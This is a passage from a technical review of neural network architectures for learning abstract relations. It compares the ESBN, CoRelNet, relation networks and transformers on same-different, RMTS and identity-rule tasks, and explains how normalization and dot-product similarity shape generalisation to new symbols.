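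External memory alone gave little advantage over the LSTM on most tasks. On same-different, distribution-of-three and identity rules, the two rival memory networks scored within about three points of the LSTM, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On RMTS, however, the Neural Turing Machine beat the LSTM by 19 points, which fits the argument that a network must store relations to compare them. But Metalearned Neural Memory was at chance on RMTS, and the transformer and the relation network, which have no external memory, did as well as the Neural Turing Machine.

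So the ESBN's advantage must come largely from how it uses its memory. Webb and colleagues included the other memory networks to distinguish the effect of separate streams from that of merely having a memory. The result favours separate streams but doesn't isolate their effect, because the ESBN's automatic comparison of embeddings and its confidence value could also account for much of the gap.

Ordinary memory networks can also handle new items. The failures in the table come from networks that trained on five characters or fewer. With half the characters held out, the Neural Turing Machine scored 99.99% on same-different, and with 85 held out it still scored 95%. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the similar success Chen and colleagues reported in *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* was partly interpolation. The items in that study were random lists of 50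 numbers, so a large enough training sample might have included close neighbours of the test items.

The same qualification applies more strongly to the transformer. On same-different, it matched the ESBN perfectly with 0, 50, 85 and 95 characters held out, and fell behind only with 98 held out, when both networks had four training problems. Training on 40 problems with five characters was enough for a network with self-attention to apply the rule to 95 new characters.

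In the most extreme condition, the transformer averaged 72.3% across ten networks. The standard error was 5.2 points, which implies that individual scores typically lay about 16 points from the average, compared with 21 points for the relation network. Some networks must therefore have done far better than others with the same architecture and equally few training problems. How well a network extended the rule depended on its random starting weights or on which two characters happened to be in its training set.

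On the harder tasks, the gap appeared with five training characters rather than two. With 15 characters, the transformer scored 99% on RMTS, 93% on distribution-of-three and 92% on identity rules. With five, it scored 80%, 32% and 67%. For RMTS and distribution-of-three, the number of training problems also fell from 10,000 to a few hundred, so either change could have caused the lower scores.

The identity rules task comes close to separating the effect of character variety from that of the number of training problems. Its training set shrank only from 10,000 problems to 8,640, of which 7,200 were distinct, but the transformer, the LSTM and the two other memory networks each lost between 25 and 30 points, while the ESBN lost less than one. For this task, the variety of characters seems to have mattered more.

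The competing networks' scores are what we would expect if they had learned only part of each rule, although matching scores don't prove that they used the same strategy. In the identity rules task, a network could ignore the first row and pick an option that already appears in the second. It would get every AAA problem right, because the second row then contains only one figure. On ABA and ABB problems it would have two candidates and guess correctly half the time, provided that both are among the options. If the three patterns are equally common, it would score 67% overall, close to the transformer (67.1%) and the Neural Turing Machine (64.9%). On distribution-of-three, a network that only ruled out the one option missing from the first row would score 33%, and four of the competing networks scored between 32% and 35%.

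The ESBN also learned faster, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems within 100 to 200 weight updates. The other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands on every task except same-different. Webb and colleagues trained the slower networks for longer where necessary, so stopping too early does not explain their low test scores.

### Why the relation network struggles with three items

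The relation network did nearly as well as the transformer on same-different and RMTS but poorly on the two tasks with rows of three. With no characters held out, it scored 36% on distribution-of-three and 42% on identity rules, where the LSTM scored 96% and 99%. Holding characters out cannot explain the poor scores, because the relation network did not learn the rules well enough even for familiar characters.

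Webb and colleagues suggest that the design favours relations between two items, whereas these rules involve three. A network can still express such a rule through pairs. In ABA, for instance, the first and third images match and the first and second do not. But *g* has to mark which pair each match belongs to, and *f* has to recover the pattern from a single sum over 81 pairs. Daigavane and colleagues go further in their ICLR Blog Track post and attribute the low scores to an inability to model relations between three objects.

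That stronger explanation is wrong, because the relation network could represent both rules but needed more training data to learn them. Webb and colleagues trained it again with 100,000 problems instead of 10,000. With half the characters held out, its accuracy rose from 51% to 85% on distribution-of-three and from 40% to 99.7% on identity rules. The standard error on distribution-of-three was almost 10 points, which is consistent with eight networks solving the task and two staying near chance.

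They could not try this with 95 characters held out, because the remaining five do not make enough different problems. They also tested a variant that processes sets of three images directly, but it helped less than the extra data. They suggest this may be because the variant processes each set in only one order. The original relation network compares every pair in both orders and every image with itself, which effectively gives it more examples of each relation. Both tasks also require comparing one set of three with another, which a function of three images still cannot do in one step.

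### How normalization changes the problem

All these comparisons depend on TCN, a step applied before any of the architectures, which rescales the embeddings of a single problem relative to one another. TCN came out of an earlier project led by Webb on visual analogies, in which the test items lay at increasing distances outside the range of the training data. It was meant to emphasise how the objects in a problem relate and discard their absolute values.

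For each of the 128 dimensions, TCN takes the values z₁ to z_T over the T images in the problem, and calculates their mean μ and spread σ:

μ = (1/T) Σₜ zₜ

σ = √((1/T) Σₜ (zₜ − μ)² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each value then becomes (zₜ − μ)/σ. The network can then multiply each dimension by a learned gain and add a learned shift, both of which are the same for every problem. Batch normalization uses the same calculation but averages over many training examples instead of over the images in one problem.

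With only two images, the formula has a drastic effect, which follows from the algebra alone. Call the two values in some dimension a and b. Their mean is (a + b)/2, so they lie (a − b)/2 above and below it, and the normalized values are

± ((a − b)/2) / √(((a − b)/2)² + ε)

If a and b are equal, both values become exactly 0. If they differ by much more than √ε, one becomes about +1 and the other about −1, regardless of the size of the difference.

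If two characters have the embeddings A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (0, 2, 1), TCN turns the pair A, B into (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the pair A, A into (0, 0, 0) twice. Any other pair of identical characters also becomes all zeros, even if the characters weren't in the training data. In the same-different task, TCN therefore turns every "same" problem into the same input and every "different" problem into a pattern of plus and minus ones. The learned gain and shift don't change this, because they are the same for all problems.

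The normalization therefore does most of the comparison before the network uses any memory or attention. It also removes the need to remember the first image until the second arrives. TCN calculates the mean from both images, so the first normalized embedding already contains information about the second image. If that embedding is all zeros, the images are identical. An LSTM could in principle answer correctly after one step, without carrying anything about the first image forward.

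The LSTM scored only 69% with five training characters because it still had to learn that any nonzero pattern means "different". For example, if O and T are the only training characters, the pairs OT and TO yield one pattern and its mirror image, and a network can learn to detect those two patterns and answer "same" otherwise. It will then wrongly answer "same" for a star and a moon if they differ in other dimensions or with other combinations of signs.

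A network that answers "same" problems correctly in training will answer all of them correctly in the test, because the input is identical, so all its mistakes must be pairs of different characters that it takes to be the same. Half the test problems are "different", so the Neural Turing Machine's score of 66.7% means that it recognised about a third of those. With 98 characters held out, it scored 53.3%, which means that it recognised only about 7% of the "different" problems, against 45% for the transformer.

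The ESBN avoids these mistakes because it takes the dot product of the two normalized embeddings. Before the learned scaling, this product is 0 for identical images. For different images, each dimension in which the embeddings differ contributes about −1, so the product is roughly minus the number of such dimensions. It doesn't matter which embedding has the larger value, because the signs that cause errors in other networks cancel out. TCN also corrects for the unequal lengths that could cause wrong matches in the ESBN's memory. In the earlier example, the embedding (2, 0) had a larger dot product with (3, 3) than with itself. After normalization, the mismatched pair scores −2 and the matched pair 0.

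Webb and colleagues also trained every network without TCN. On the same-different task, removing TCN reverses the ranking of the ESBN and the other networks. The figures are again test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Without TCN, *m* = 0 | Without TCN, *m* = 85 | Without TCN, *m* = 95 | With TCN, *m* = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 100.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 73.7 | 100.0 |
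| Relation network | 100.0 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 99.9 |
| PrediNet | 100.0 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 67.2 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 99.0 | 84.9 | 57.0 | 66.7 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 98.9 | 88.6 | 59.1 | 72.0 |
| LSTM | 88.2 | 85.5 | 61.8 | 69.4 |

Without TCN, the ESBN remained at chance (50%) even with familiar characters, so it had not learned the task. Webb and colleagues report that training failed to converge, even though they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to a tenth of its usual value. They caution that longer training or other settings might have helped some of the networks, but they didn't pursue this because TCN worked so well. The result therefore doesn't show that the architecture needs TCN.

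One possible cause of the failure is that the encoder never outputs negative numbers, so the dot product of any two embeddings is at least zero and usually positive. If the scores for matching and mismatching images are both large, the confidence values for both are close to 1 at the start of training. The controller then receives almost the same signal in both cases and has little difference to learn from. TCN removes this problem by making the scores for mismatches negative.

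PrediNet did best without TCN, as one would expect from its built-in subtraction, and TCN made it worse on this task. The relation network, by contrast, extended the rule almost perfectly from five characters with TCN but failed even from 15 without it. Its high score in the main comparison therefore depends at least as much on the normalization as on the sum over pairs.

In RMTS, Webb and colleagues applied TCN separately to the source pair and to each target pair because they found this useful. By the same algebra, each pair of identical images becomes zeros and each pair of different images becomes plus and minus ones. The network then only has to find the target pair with the same type of pattern as the source, without working out whether the images in each pair match. It also gets information about which images belong together. This makes the task considerably easier than the version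 animals and children face. Without TCN, every network, including the ESBN, was at or near chance on RMTS with 95 characters held out.

The other two tasks provide better evidence that the ESBN's architecture itself helps, even if its perfect score on same-different is largely due to TCN. In these tasks, TCN normalizes all nine images of a problem together, so it doesn't reduce a matching pair to zeros, and the answer can't be read from any single embedding. Without TCN and with 95 characters held out, the ESBN still scored 95% on identity rules, while the next best model, the transformer, scored 39%. On distribution-of-three, the ESBN scored 62% and the transformer 28%.

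### Independent checks

Daigavane and colleagues retrained only the ESBN, and they call this a "qualitative validation" in the abstract of their ICLR Blog Track post. It is stronger evidence for the account of how the keys develop than for any of the accuracies.

Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues (2023) ran a fuller check in *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*. They trained ten networks per condition and held out as many characters as possible, which was 98 for same-different and 95 for the other tasks. Their ESBN scored 100% on same-different, 95.9% on RMTS, 99.5% on distribution-of-three and 99.4% on identity rules, all within one percentage point of the original results.

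Carzaniga and colleagues' transformer matched the original results less closely. It scored 79.1% on RMTS, almost exactly as before, but 58.7% on same-different instead of 72.3%, and 32.8% on identity rules instead of 67.1%. They describe their results as in line with the earlier ones, and the ESBN does perform best in both studies. But the transformer's score on identity rules fell by about half, probably because the two groups trained it differently. Webb and colleagues, for example, had given it extra training on that task. We can therefore be much more confident that the ESBN performs better than about how much better it performs.

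Small changes can also harm the ESBN. When Carzaniga and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, accuracy on RMTS rose to 100%, but accuracy on same-different with 95 characters held out dropped to 70%. The spread of the scores is consistent with four networks solving the task and six performing at chance. The researchers confirmed the drop in 100 runs. But the same version scored 100% with 98 characters held out, so training on fewer characters does not always make the problem harder for this network.

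Their main experiment replaced the LSTM controller with an MLP, which has no hidden state to carry information from one image to the next. They added a position vector to each retrieved key so that the network could distinguish the steps in the sequence. The best version overall, which also used cosine similarity and a different activation function, had fewer than half the parameters of the original. It scored 100% on same-different and RMTS and about 99% on the other two tasks.

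Without the position vectors, accuracy on identity rules fell to 66%, almost exactly what a network would get if it could not tell ABA from ABB. Removing the vectors made little difference on the other three tasks.

Carzaniga and colleagues also trained their version without TCN. It still reached 90% on RMTS, where the original ESBN had been at chance, and they conclude that TCN helps but is not necessary. Their same-different results do not support this conclusion, since none of the three network sizes they tried scored above 53%.

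The version with an MLP controller shows that the ESBN doesn't need a recurrent controller, but it kept the external memory, which was then the only part of the network that could carry information from one image to the next.

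## Removing the memory and keeping only the similarity scores

Networks can also learn these relations without external memory. In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) replaced the ESBN's memory and recurrent controller with a table of similarity scores and a plain MLP that reads it. This model, the Compositional Relational Network (CoRelNet), applied the rules to new characters even better than the ESBN on the four tasks, with 98 characters held out for same-different and 95 for the other three. The ESBN had left little room for improvement, but CoRelNet has far fewer parts.

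### From embeddings to a table of scores

CoRelNet starts like the other networks, with an encoder and temporal context normalization (TCN). It then does three things:

1. It takes the dot product of every embedding with every embedding in the problem, including itself.
2. It applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table: Rᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢ · zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zᵢ · zₗ).
3. It joins the rows into a single list and feeds the list to an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, which outputs the answer.

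The list has 4 numbers in a same-different problem, 36 in RMTS and 81 in the other two tasks. These numbers are the only information the MLP gets about the pictures. It has separate weights for each number, so it can learn, for example, what it means for the third picture to match the fifth.

The toy embeddings from the ESBN example show what this similarity matrix looks like. Let A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), again without TCN.

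| Sequence | Item | Dot products with items 1, 2 and 3 | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 1 | 4, 0, 4 | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 |
| | 2 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 |
| | 3 | 4, 0, 4 | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 |
| A, B, B | 1 | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 |
| | 2 | 0, 4, 4 | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 |
| | 3 | 0, 4, 4 | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 |

Replacing A with C = (1.6, 1.2) and B with D = (1.2, −1.6) leaves the dot products unchanged. The dot product of C with itself is 2.56 + 1.44 = 4, D with itself gives 1.44 + 2.56 = 4, and C with D gives 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The sequence C, D, C therefore produces the same matrix as A, B, A, and C, D, D produces the same matrix as A, B, B. An MLP that has learned to recognise the pattern ABA from A and B receives an identical input for C, D, C.

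Rotating or mirroring a whole set of vectors together doesn't change their dot products. As with the ESBN, transfer therefore depends on whether the encoder gives new characters embeddings with lengths and angles similar to those of the training characters.

With two items, the matrix always separates "same" from "different". If the items are identical, all four dot products are equal and the softmax turns each of them into 0.5. If the embeddings a and b differ, the two diagonal entries are σ(a·a − a·b) and σ(b·b − a·b), where σ again maps 0 to 0.5 and larger numbers to values closer to 1. The two differences add up to |a − b|², which is positive, so at least one difference is positive and its entry is above 0.5. CoRelNet therefore doesn't need the ESBN's confidence value, because the softmax compares each item's scores with other items to its score with itself.

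### The ESBN's lookup done in parallel

When the ESBN processes image *t*, it takes the dot product of that image's embedding with each embedding in memory. These dot products are the first *t* − 1 scores in row *t* of CoRelNet's matrix. After the last image, the ESBN has calculated every score below the diagonal, which covers each pair of images once because a·b equals b·a. In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues likewise describe CoRelNet as a parallel version of the ESBN's retrieval.

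The softmax differs slightly because the ESBN divides its weights only among earlier images, but one set of weights can be converted into the other. In the third row for A, B, A, the first two entries are 0.495 and 0.009. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.98 and 0.02, the weights that the ESBN calculated at its third step.

The ESBN then uses these weights to blend keys. Suppose its keys were simple position labels, (1, 0, 0) for the first image and (0, 1, 0) for the second. The blend 0.98k₁ + 0.02k₂ would be (0.98, 0.02, 0), which is the list of weights. CoRelNet is thus roughly an ESBN with fixed position labels as keys and an MLP that reads all the rows at once instead of an LSTM that reads them one by one. Webb and colleagues add that reading the rows all at once makes training easier, because in a recurrent network the error signal has to travel back through every step and can fade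 on the way.

Self-attention also starts with such a table, although it computes the scores from learned queries and keys. It then replaces each embedding with a weighted sum of values, Σⱼ Rᵢⱼvⱼ. If the values are the embeddings themselves, the third item in A, B, A becomes 0.99A + 0.01B, or about (1.98, 0.02), and the third item in C, D, C becomes about (1.60, 1.17). These outputs differ even though the weights are identical, so the later layers still have to generalize to new characters.

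The weighted sum can also hide whether two items match. The average of two copies of A is A, which is also the result when a single A matches nothing else. A transformer can avoid this with learned values and position signals, but later layers then receive the information about matches mixed with the items' features. CoRelNet skips the sum and passes on the weights.

These four tasks do not require external memory in any of the three senses. CoRelNet can represent the rules, it learns them from the same scarce data, and it extends them to new characters. All of this holds for RMTS, for which Puebla and Bowers thought a machine would need registers. All 36 scores reach the MLP together, so its hidden units can compare the source pair's score with those of the target pairs in a single pass. Like a transformer, CoRelNet must keep all the embeddings until the last picture arrives. A system that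 received the items one at a time and could not keep them all available at once would still need some way to store them.

The result is weaker evidence about whether networks need attention. CoRelNet shows that a network can do without the transformer's full layer, but it keeps little besides the comparison at the core of that layer. Kerg and colleagues themselves call the matrix entries "self-attention coefficients".

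### Which parts matter

The experiments with the ESBN did not settle whether it helps to keep the embeddings away from the part of the network that makes the decision. Kerg and colleagues tested this by adding the embeddings to that part's input in three models: the ESBN, CoRelNet, and CoRelNet-T, a variant in which a transformer reads the similarity matrix row by row. Average accuracy on held-out characters fell, although the difference was small for distribution-of-three. All three models still received the similarity scores, so they could still have learned a rule that generalises, but with so few training characters they also fitted details of those characters. This test gives more direct evidence that isolating the embeddings helps than any comparison between whole architectures.

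In their second change, Kerg and colleagues replaced the dot product zᵢ · zⱼ with (W₁zᵢ) · (W₂zⱼ), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, much like the query and key maps of a transformer. This equals the original dot product if both matrices leave the embeddings unchanged, but the models did not learn this solution and no longer generalised well.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the training characters have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a new character has (0, 0, 1). Training adjusts how the matrices treat the first two dimensions but not the third, so the new character's score with itself depends on the random starting weights and may be lower than its score with another character.

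Kerg and colleagues explain the advantage of the ordinary dot product by saying that it always scores identical objects higher than different ones, though embeddings of unequal length can be an exception. When two embeddings a and b differ, the average of a·a and b·b is still always larger than a·b. This is true even for embeddings the network has never encountered, whereas a learned comparison doesn't guarantee it.

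Altabaa and Lafferty (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, found the same pattern in a larger network related to CoRelNet. When they let the two sides of each comparison use different learned maps, the network fitted its training data but failed on new cases.

The third change was to leave the encoder untrained. As with the ESBN, this did not hurt performance on the four basic tasks. It did matter when Kerg and colleagues put each shape on a coloured background and had the networks compare only the shapes. A star on red and a star on blue then count as the same, but an untrained encoder gives them different embeddings. Even trained encoders often needed a strong penalty on large embedding values to do well.

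The problem became much easier when shapes and colours came as separate pictures, in the order shape, colour, shape, colour. CoRelNet stayed close to perfect even with 98 shapes held out, while the ESBN and the transformer got worse as more shapes were held out. In this version the irrelevant scores are always in the same places in the matrix, so the MLP can learn to ignore them. With coloured backgrounds, one score combines shape and colour, and the MLP cannot separate the two.

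### Relations missing from the training data

Besides new characters, Kerg and colleagues tested the networks on patterns that did not appear in training. In one version of RMTS, the networks had to match triplets instead of pairs. They were trained on the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA and tested on ABC and AAB. In a version of identity rules with four items per row, the training rows had at most two distinct items and the test rows had exactly three. With 94 characters held out as well, CoRelNet was nearly perfect on both tasks and did better than the ESBN and the transformer.

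The model did much worse on identity rules when the training set also lacked the patterns ABAA and ABAB. Leaving out only one of them made no difference. Kerg and colleagues suggest that without both, the training data lacked some basic elements from which the other patterns can be built.

The patterns suggest a more specific explanation. Among those with two distinct items, only ABAA and ABAB have a second item that differs from both its neighbours. The network therefore meets this combination of mismatches in training unless both patterns are removed, and test patterns such as ABCA contain it. CoRelNet can thus combine familiar matches and mismatches in new ways, but has no general concept of a pattern that would cover combinations it never met in training.

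### A test with different shapes and more rules

Relational Games, which Shanahan and colleagues introduced together with PrediNet, uses small coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid. The networks train on pentominoes, which are made of five squares, and are tested on either hexominoes, which are made of six, or striped shapes, which look quite different. The table shows the percentage accuracy on hexominoes that Kerg and colleagues report. They presented the nine cells one after another and used TCN.

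| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | PrediNet | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 94.7 | 60.9 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 50 |
| Row matching | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50 |
| Left-of | 99.2 | 49.9 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 50 |
| Colour/shape | 47.2 | 31.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 25 |

In the "same" task, two of the nine cells contain an object, and the network judges whether the objects match in shape, colour and orientation. PrediNet and the transformer both did better than CoRelNet here, and even the LSTM reached 96.4%. The ESBN's scores varied widely between runs. Most of the cells are blank, so most of the matches in the ESBN's memory are between blanks, which may have made training harder.

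In the row matching task, a network must decide whether the top and bottom rows follow the same pattern, such as AAB. Only the ESBN, CoRelNet and CoRelNet-T did better than chance. Short training may explain part of the gap, since the networks had only 2,500 weight updates. Altabaa and Lafferty trained networks on a similar task with 50 passes through the training data and no TCN. PrediNet reached 71% and the transformer 63%, still far below CoRelNet's 94%.

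Left-of is true if the darker of two objects is to the left of the other. CoRelNet's success on this task is surprising, because the dot product of a dark object with a bright one is the same in either order. The MLP probably gets the answer from the diagonal, which contains each object's dot product with itself. A brighter object may well get a longer embedding, which would make this dot product larger. If so, the similarity scores still carry some information about single objects. The ESBN, which never compares an image with itself, scored at chance.

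In the colour/shape task, the network must report separately whether two objects share a colour and whether they share a shape, which gives four possible answers. One similarity score per pair cannot easily express both relations. If the four answers were equally common, a network that recognised only the pairs alike in both respects, and guessed among the other three answers for the rest, would score 50%. CoRelNet scored 47%, while the transformer, which keeps the items' features, scored 89%.

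### The relational bottleneck

Webb and colleagues call the feature these models share a relational bottleneck, which they define as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the part of a system that reasons. They argue that the bottleneck allows the ESBN, CoRelNet and some forms of attention to learn abstract rules from little data, and that it may also help explain how people do so.

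They state the idea in terms of information theory. X is the input, Y is the correct answer, and Z is whatever reaches the reasoning part of the network. The mutual information I(Z;Y) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. A good Z keeps everything in the input that bears on the answer, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and as little else as possible. A task is relational if some Z that meets this condition consists only of relations r(xᵢ, xⱼ) between different items. For such tasks, a bottleneck leaves the network fewer representations to search, including at least one that is good enough.

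That argument is sound, but it guarantees a solution only if every possible relation is available, and a real network computes just a few. The colour/shape task is relational by this definition, yet CoRelNet fails it because its single score per pair loses information the task requires. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that both the ESBN and CoRelNet, as originally designed, handle relations along only one dimension.

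Altabaa and Lafferty tested networks on the card game *Set*, in which each card has a colour, a number, a shape and a fill. Three cards form a "set" if each attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. The networks had to report whether five cards contained a set. CoRelNet scored 56%, where guessing gives about 50%. Their own network, which computes 16 similarity scores per pair and then detects patterns among groups of three cards, scored 98%. When they reduced it to one score per pair, one of ten runs still reached 98.5%, while the others stayed below 65%. A single score can therefore be enough for this task, but networks rarely learn to use it.

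Many tasks also need information about the items themselves. Webb and colleagues suggest a more graded bottleneck because human reasoning mixes abstract and concrete influences. A sentence, for example, depends on its words as well as on how they relate. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained small language models on 10 million words and replaced some of the ordinary attention heads with heads that pass on relations. The best of these models got 70.7% on a test of grammar, against 68.2% for the best standard transformer. The two kinds of model also differed in other details, so the new heads may not account for the whole gain. Giving a larger share of the heads to relations tended to lower the score.

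### Does the dot product give away the answer?

One could object that CoRelNet, like the ESBN, never learns what "same" means, because the dot product already measures similarity. On the same-different task, the MLP only has to distinguish a matrix of four 0.5s from any other matrix. The experiment with learned projections supports this objection, because models that had to learn their own comparison did not learn one that worked for new items.

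Altabaa and Lafferty make a similar objection to TCN, saying it makes generalisation to new objects "trivial", so they tested CoRelNet on Relational Games without TCN. The network still scored 99% on "same" with hexominoes, but only 72% with striped shapes, where the transformer scored 99% and an ordinary convolutional network 98%. On the row-matching task, its accuracy fell from 94% with hexominoes to 58% with stripes. Kerg and colleagues, who used TCN, had reported 90% on "same" and 95% on row matching with stripes. The two studies also differ in other ways, including image size and length of training, but much of CoRelNet's ability to handle a change in appearance seems to come from TCN.

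The objection is strongest for the same-different task. In RMTS and identity rules, the network still has to learn how to combine the comparisons, and the tests with missing patterns show that it learns more than a list of training examples. The encoder can also learn which features to compare. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained a network to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness, with the answer computed directly from the distance between their embeddings. The network learned faster than a plain one and generalised sooner to sizes and brightness levels outside the training range, and its embeddings represented size and brightness along separate directions. But the correct answer was itself a kind of distance, so this design was also close to the solution before training began.

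A more recent design leaves more of the comparison to learning. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) converts each object's embedding into a string of bits. For each pair of objects, one small lookup table receives the first bit of both, another receives the second bit of both, and so on. Training sets each table's four entries, one for each combination of two bits, so a table can learn to detect equality or any of 15 other functions. Further lookup tables combine the results. This reasoning stage uses neither dot products nor attention, although the stage that locates the objects does use attention.

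With 95 of 100 characters held out, the network scored 98.6% on same-different and 88.5% on RMTS. It thus learned a comparison that extends to new items, with the help of a normalization step similar to TCN. This is probably because even a few training characters produce most of the four combinations for most of the tables, so few combinations are new at test.

Eren and colleagues did build in the pairing of corresponding bits. When they let training choose which bits to compare, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 65.9% on RMTS and from 84.4% to 67.1% on distribution-of-three. Something very similar happened to CoRelNet with learned projections. When data are scarce, a network seems to need a built-in way to line up the same features of two items, but this need not be a dot product.

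With far more data, a network may not need a built-in bottleneck. Yang and colleagues describe the attention heads that convert words into abstract variables in a large language model as an emergent version of the Abstractor, an architecture that has such a bottleneck. The model acquired these heads through training on text.

### Where a memory still helps

CoRelNet's simplicity limits it to a fixed number of items. An MLP built for nine pictures has weights for 81 scores, but none for the 19 scores a tenth picture would add. The transformer in CoRelNet-T has a similar problem, since each added picture makes every row of the matrix longer. The ESBN uses the same weights at every step, so it can in principle handle any number of pictures. Kerg and colleagues therefore claim the MLP is the best choice only for problems with a fixed number of objects.

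The ESBN did well at counting, a task of variable length. Webb and colleagues describe a study based on the "give-N" test, in which an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of objects. Children learn the first few numbers slowly, one by one, and then seem to grasp the rest quickly. The ESBN showed the same pattern, with the change at about five. A transformer took roughly the same time to learn each number, and an LSTM took longer for each new one. The ESBN had learned to stop when the current number matched the target held in its memory, a procedure that works for any number. The study compared only these three networks, so it doesn't show whether the memory or the bottleneck was responsible.

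The case for memory is stronger when the relation is not visible in the items. *A Cognitive Model for Learning Abstract Relational Structures from Memory-Based Decision-Making Tasks* (2024) presents a model that has to learn a hidden ranking of seven photographs. In each trial it receives two photographs that are neighbours in the ranking, judges which is higher, and gets a reward if it is right. The photographs themselves contain no clue to their rank, so a matrix of their similarities would not help. The model can learn the ranking only from the rewards in earlier trials, so it has to retain that information in some form.

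The model's memory links each abstract rank to a photograph. After every correct answer, the model moves the stored contents most of the way towards the photographs it has just seen, which lets it overwrite early mistakes. After training on 600 sets of photographs, it earned almost full rewards on 100 new sets from other categories.

None of the competing models managed this. An LSTM, a Neural Turing Machine and a related memory network did not transfer what they had learned to new photographs. A transformer failed even on the training sets, as did a version of the model whose memory could add new links but not erase old ones. The ESBN was not in the comparison, but it might have the same problem because it never erases anything either.

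These failures don't prove that the task needs an external memory, since an LSTM could in principle keep the ranking in its hidden state. The task also involves rank rather than sameness. But the same difficulty would arise in a same-different task if the network couldn't tell whether two items were "the same" by comparing their pictures, and had to use something it had learned about them earlier, such as who owns each one.

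## Attention in transformers trained from scratch

A standard transformer compares items much as CoRelNet does, but it passes on a mixture of the items' features instead of the comparisons. It can still learn "same" and apply it to new symbols if its training data are varied enough, which has been proved for a simplified transformer. Several modified designs are meant to learn this from less data.

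### Two items in one layer

This example reuses the toy embeddings A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 2), which serve directly as queries and keys. Each value is an item's embedding followed by two numbers that mark its position, (1, 0) for the first item and (0, 1) for the second. The table shows what the first item of each pair receives.

| Pair | Weights for the first item | Output: features | Output: position marks |
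|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B, B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.98 and 0.02 | 1.96, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.02 |

The features are almost identical for A, A and A, B, although the answers differ. The position marks reproduce the attention weights, which are the same for A, A and B, B. If a later layer used only the two position marks, its rule would also apply to new characters. But it also receives the two features, and with few training characters it can reduce its errors just as well by using those. Transformers also add each item's own embedding to its output, which brings in more of the features. In *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) argue that this mixing is why transformers need so much data to learn relations.

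### A proof for unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, study template tasks. A template is a string with wildcards, which stand for any symbol. The same-different task has two templates, αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. Each training example is a template whose wildcards have been replaced with symbols, using different symbols for different wildcards. If the training examples are AA, BB, AB and BA, the network must later give CC the label +1 and CD the label −1.

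Many other tasks fit this format, such as a short program that sets α to 1 and β to −1 and then prints one of them, with variable names that change from example to example. The distribution-of-three task has 144 templates, and a version of RMTS with triplets has 40. Each symbol here is a token with its own embedding, unlike the pictures in the earlier experiments.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve any such task whose labels are numbers, as long as there are finitely many templates and no string fits two of them. Their proof assumes an extremely wide network in which only the final layer learns and all other weights keep their random starting values. For any string that fits a template, including one made of unseen symbols, the error then satisfies

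|prediction − correct label| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *c* and *C* are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The number ρ measures how varied the symbols are. It is 1 divided by the highest probability with which any one symbol appears as a substitute in any one template. Collecting more examples with the same few symbols reduces only the first term, so the guarantee requires both many examples and many symbols.

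A network trained in this way in effect compares a new string with every training string and combines their labels according to how similar they are. If two strings have no symbols in common, their similarity K depends only on their templates. For the same-different task, the possible values form a small table:

N = [K(AA, BB), K(AA, BC); K(BC, AA), K(AB, CD)]

If this matrix is invertible, CC and CD have different patterns of similarity to the training strings, and the network gives CC roughly the average label of the "same" examples. If all the matrix's entries are equal, as in a plain MLP, the network can't distinguish the two templates.

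The toy embeddings suggest why the entries differ in a transformer. Suppose an attention head with random weights attends equally to both items. For A, A the output is (2, 0), which has length 2. For A, B it is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Any other two embeddings of length 2 at right angles give the same two lengths, and random embeddings in many dimensions nearly meet this condition. The output's direction changes with the symbols, but the output is longer when they match.

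### How many symbols it takes

In the same-different task with *v* equally likely training symbols, each αβ example contains two of them, so each symbol appears with probability 2/*v* and ρ is *v*/2. Halving the term √(1/ρ) therefore takes four times as many symbols.

*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) explains the need for variety through collisions, which occur when two training strings happen to share a symbol. The similarity between such strings reflects the shared symbol as well as the pattern. According to the paper's formula, two randomly chosen "different" examples share at least one symbol with probability (4*v* − 6)/(*v*(*v* − 1)). The table applies both formulas to several training sets.

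| Training symbols | ρ | √(1/ρ) | Chance that two "different" examples share a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.37 | 26% |
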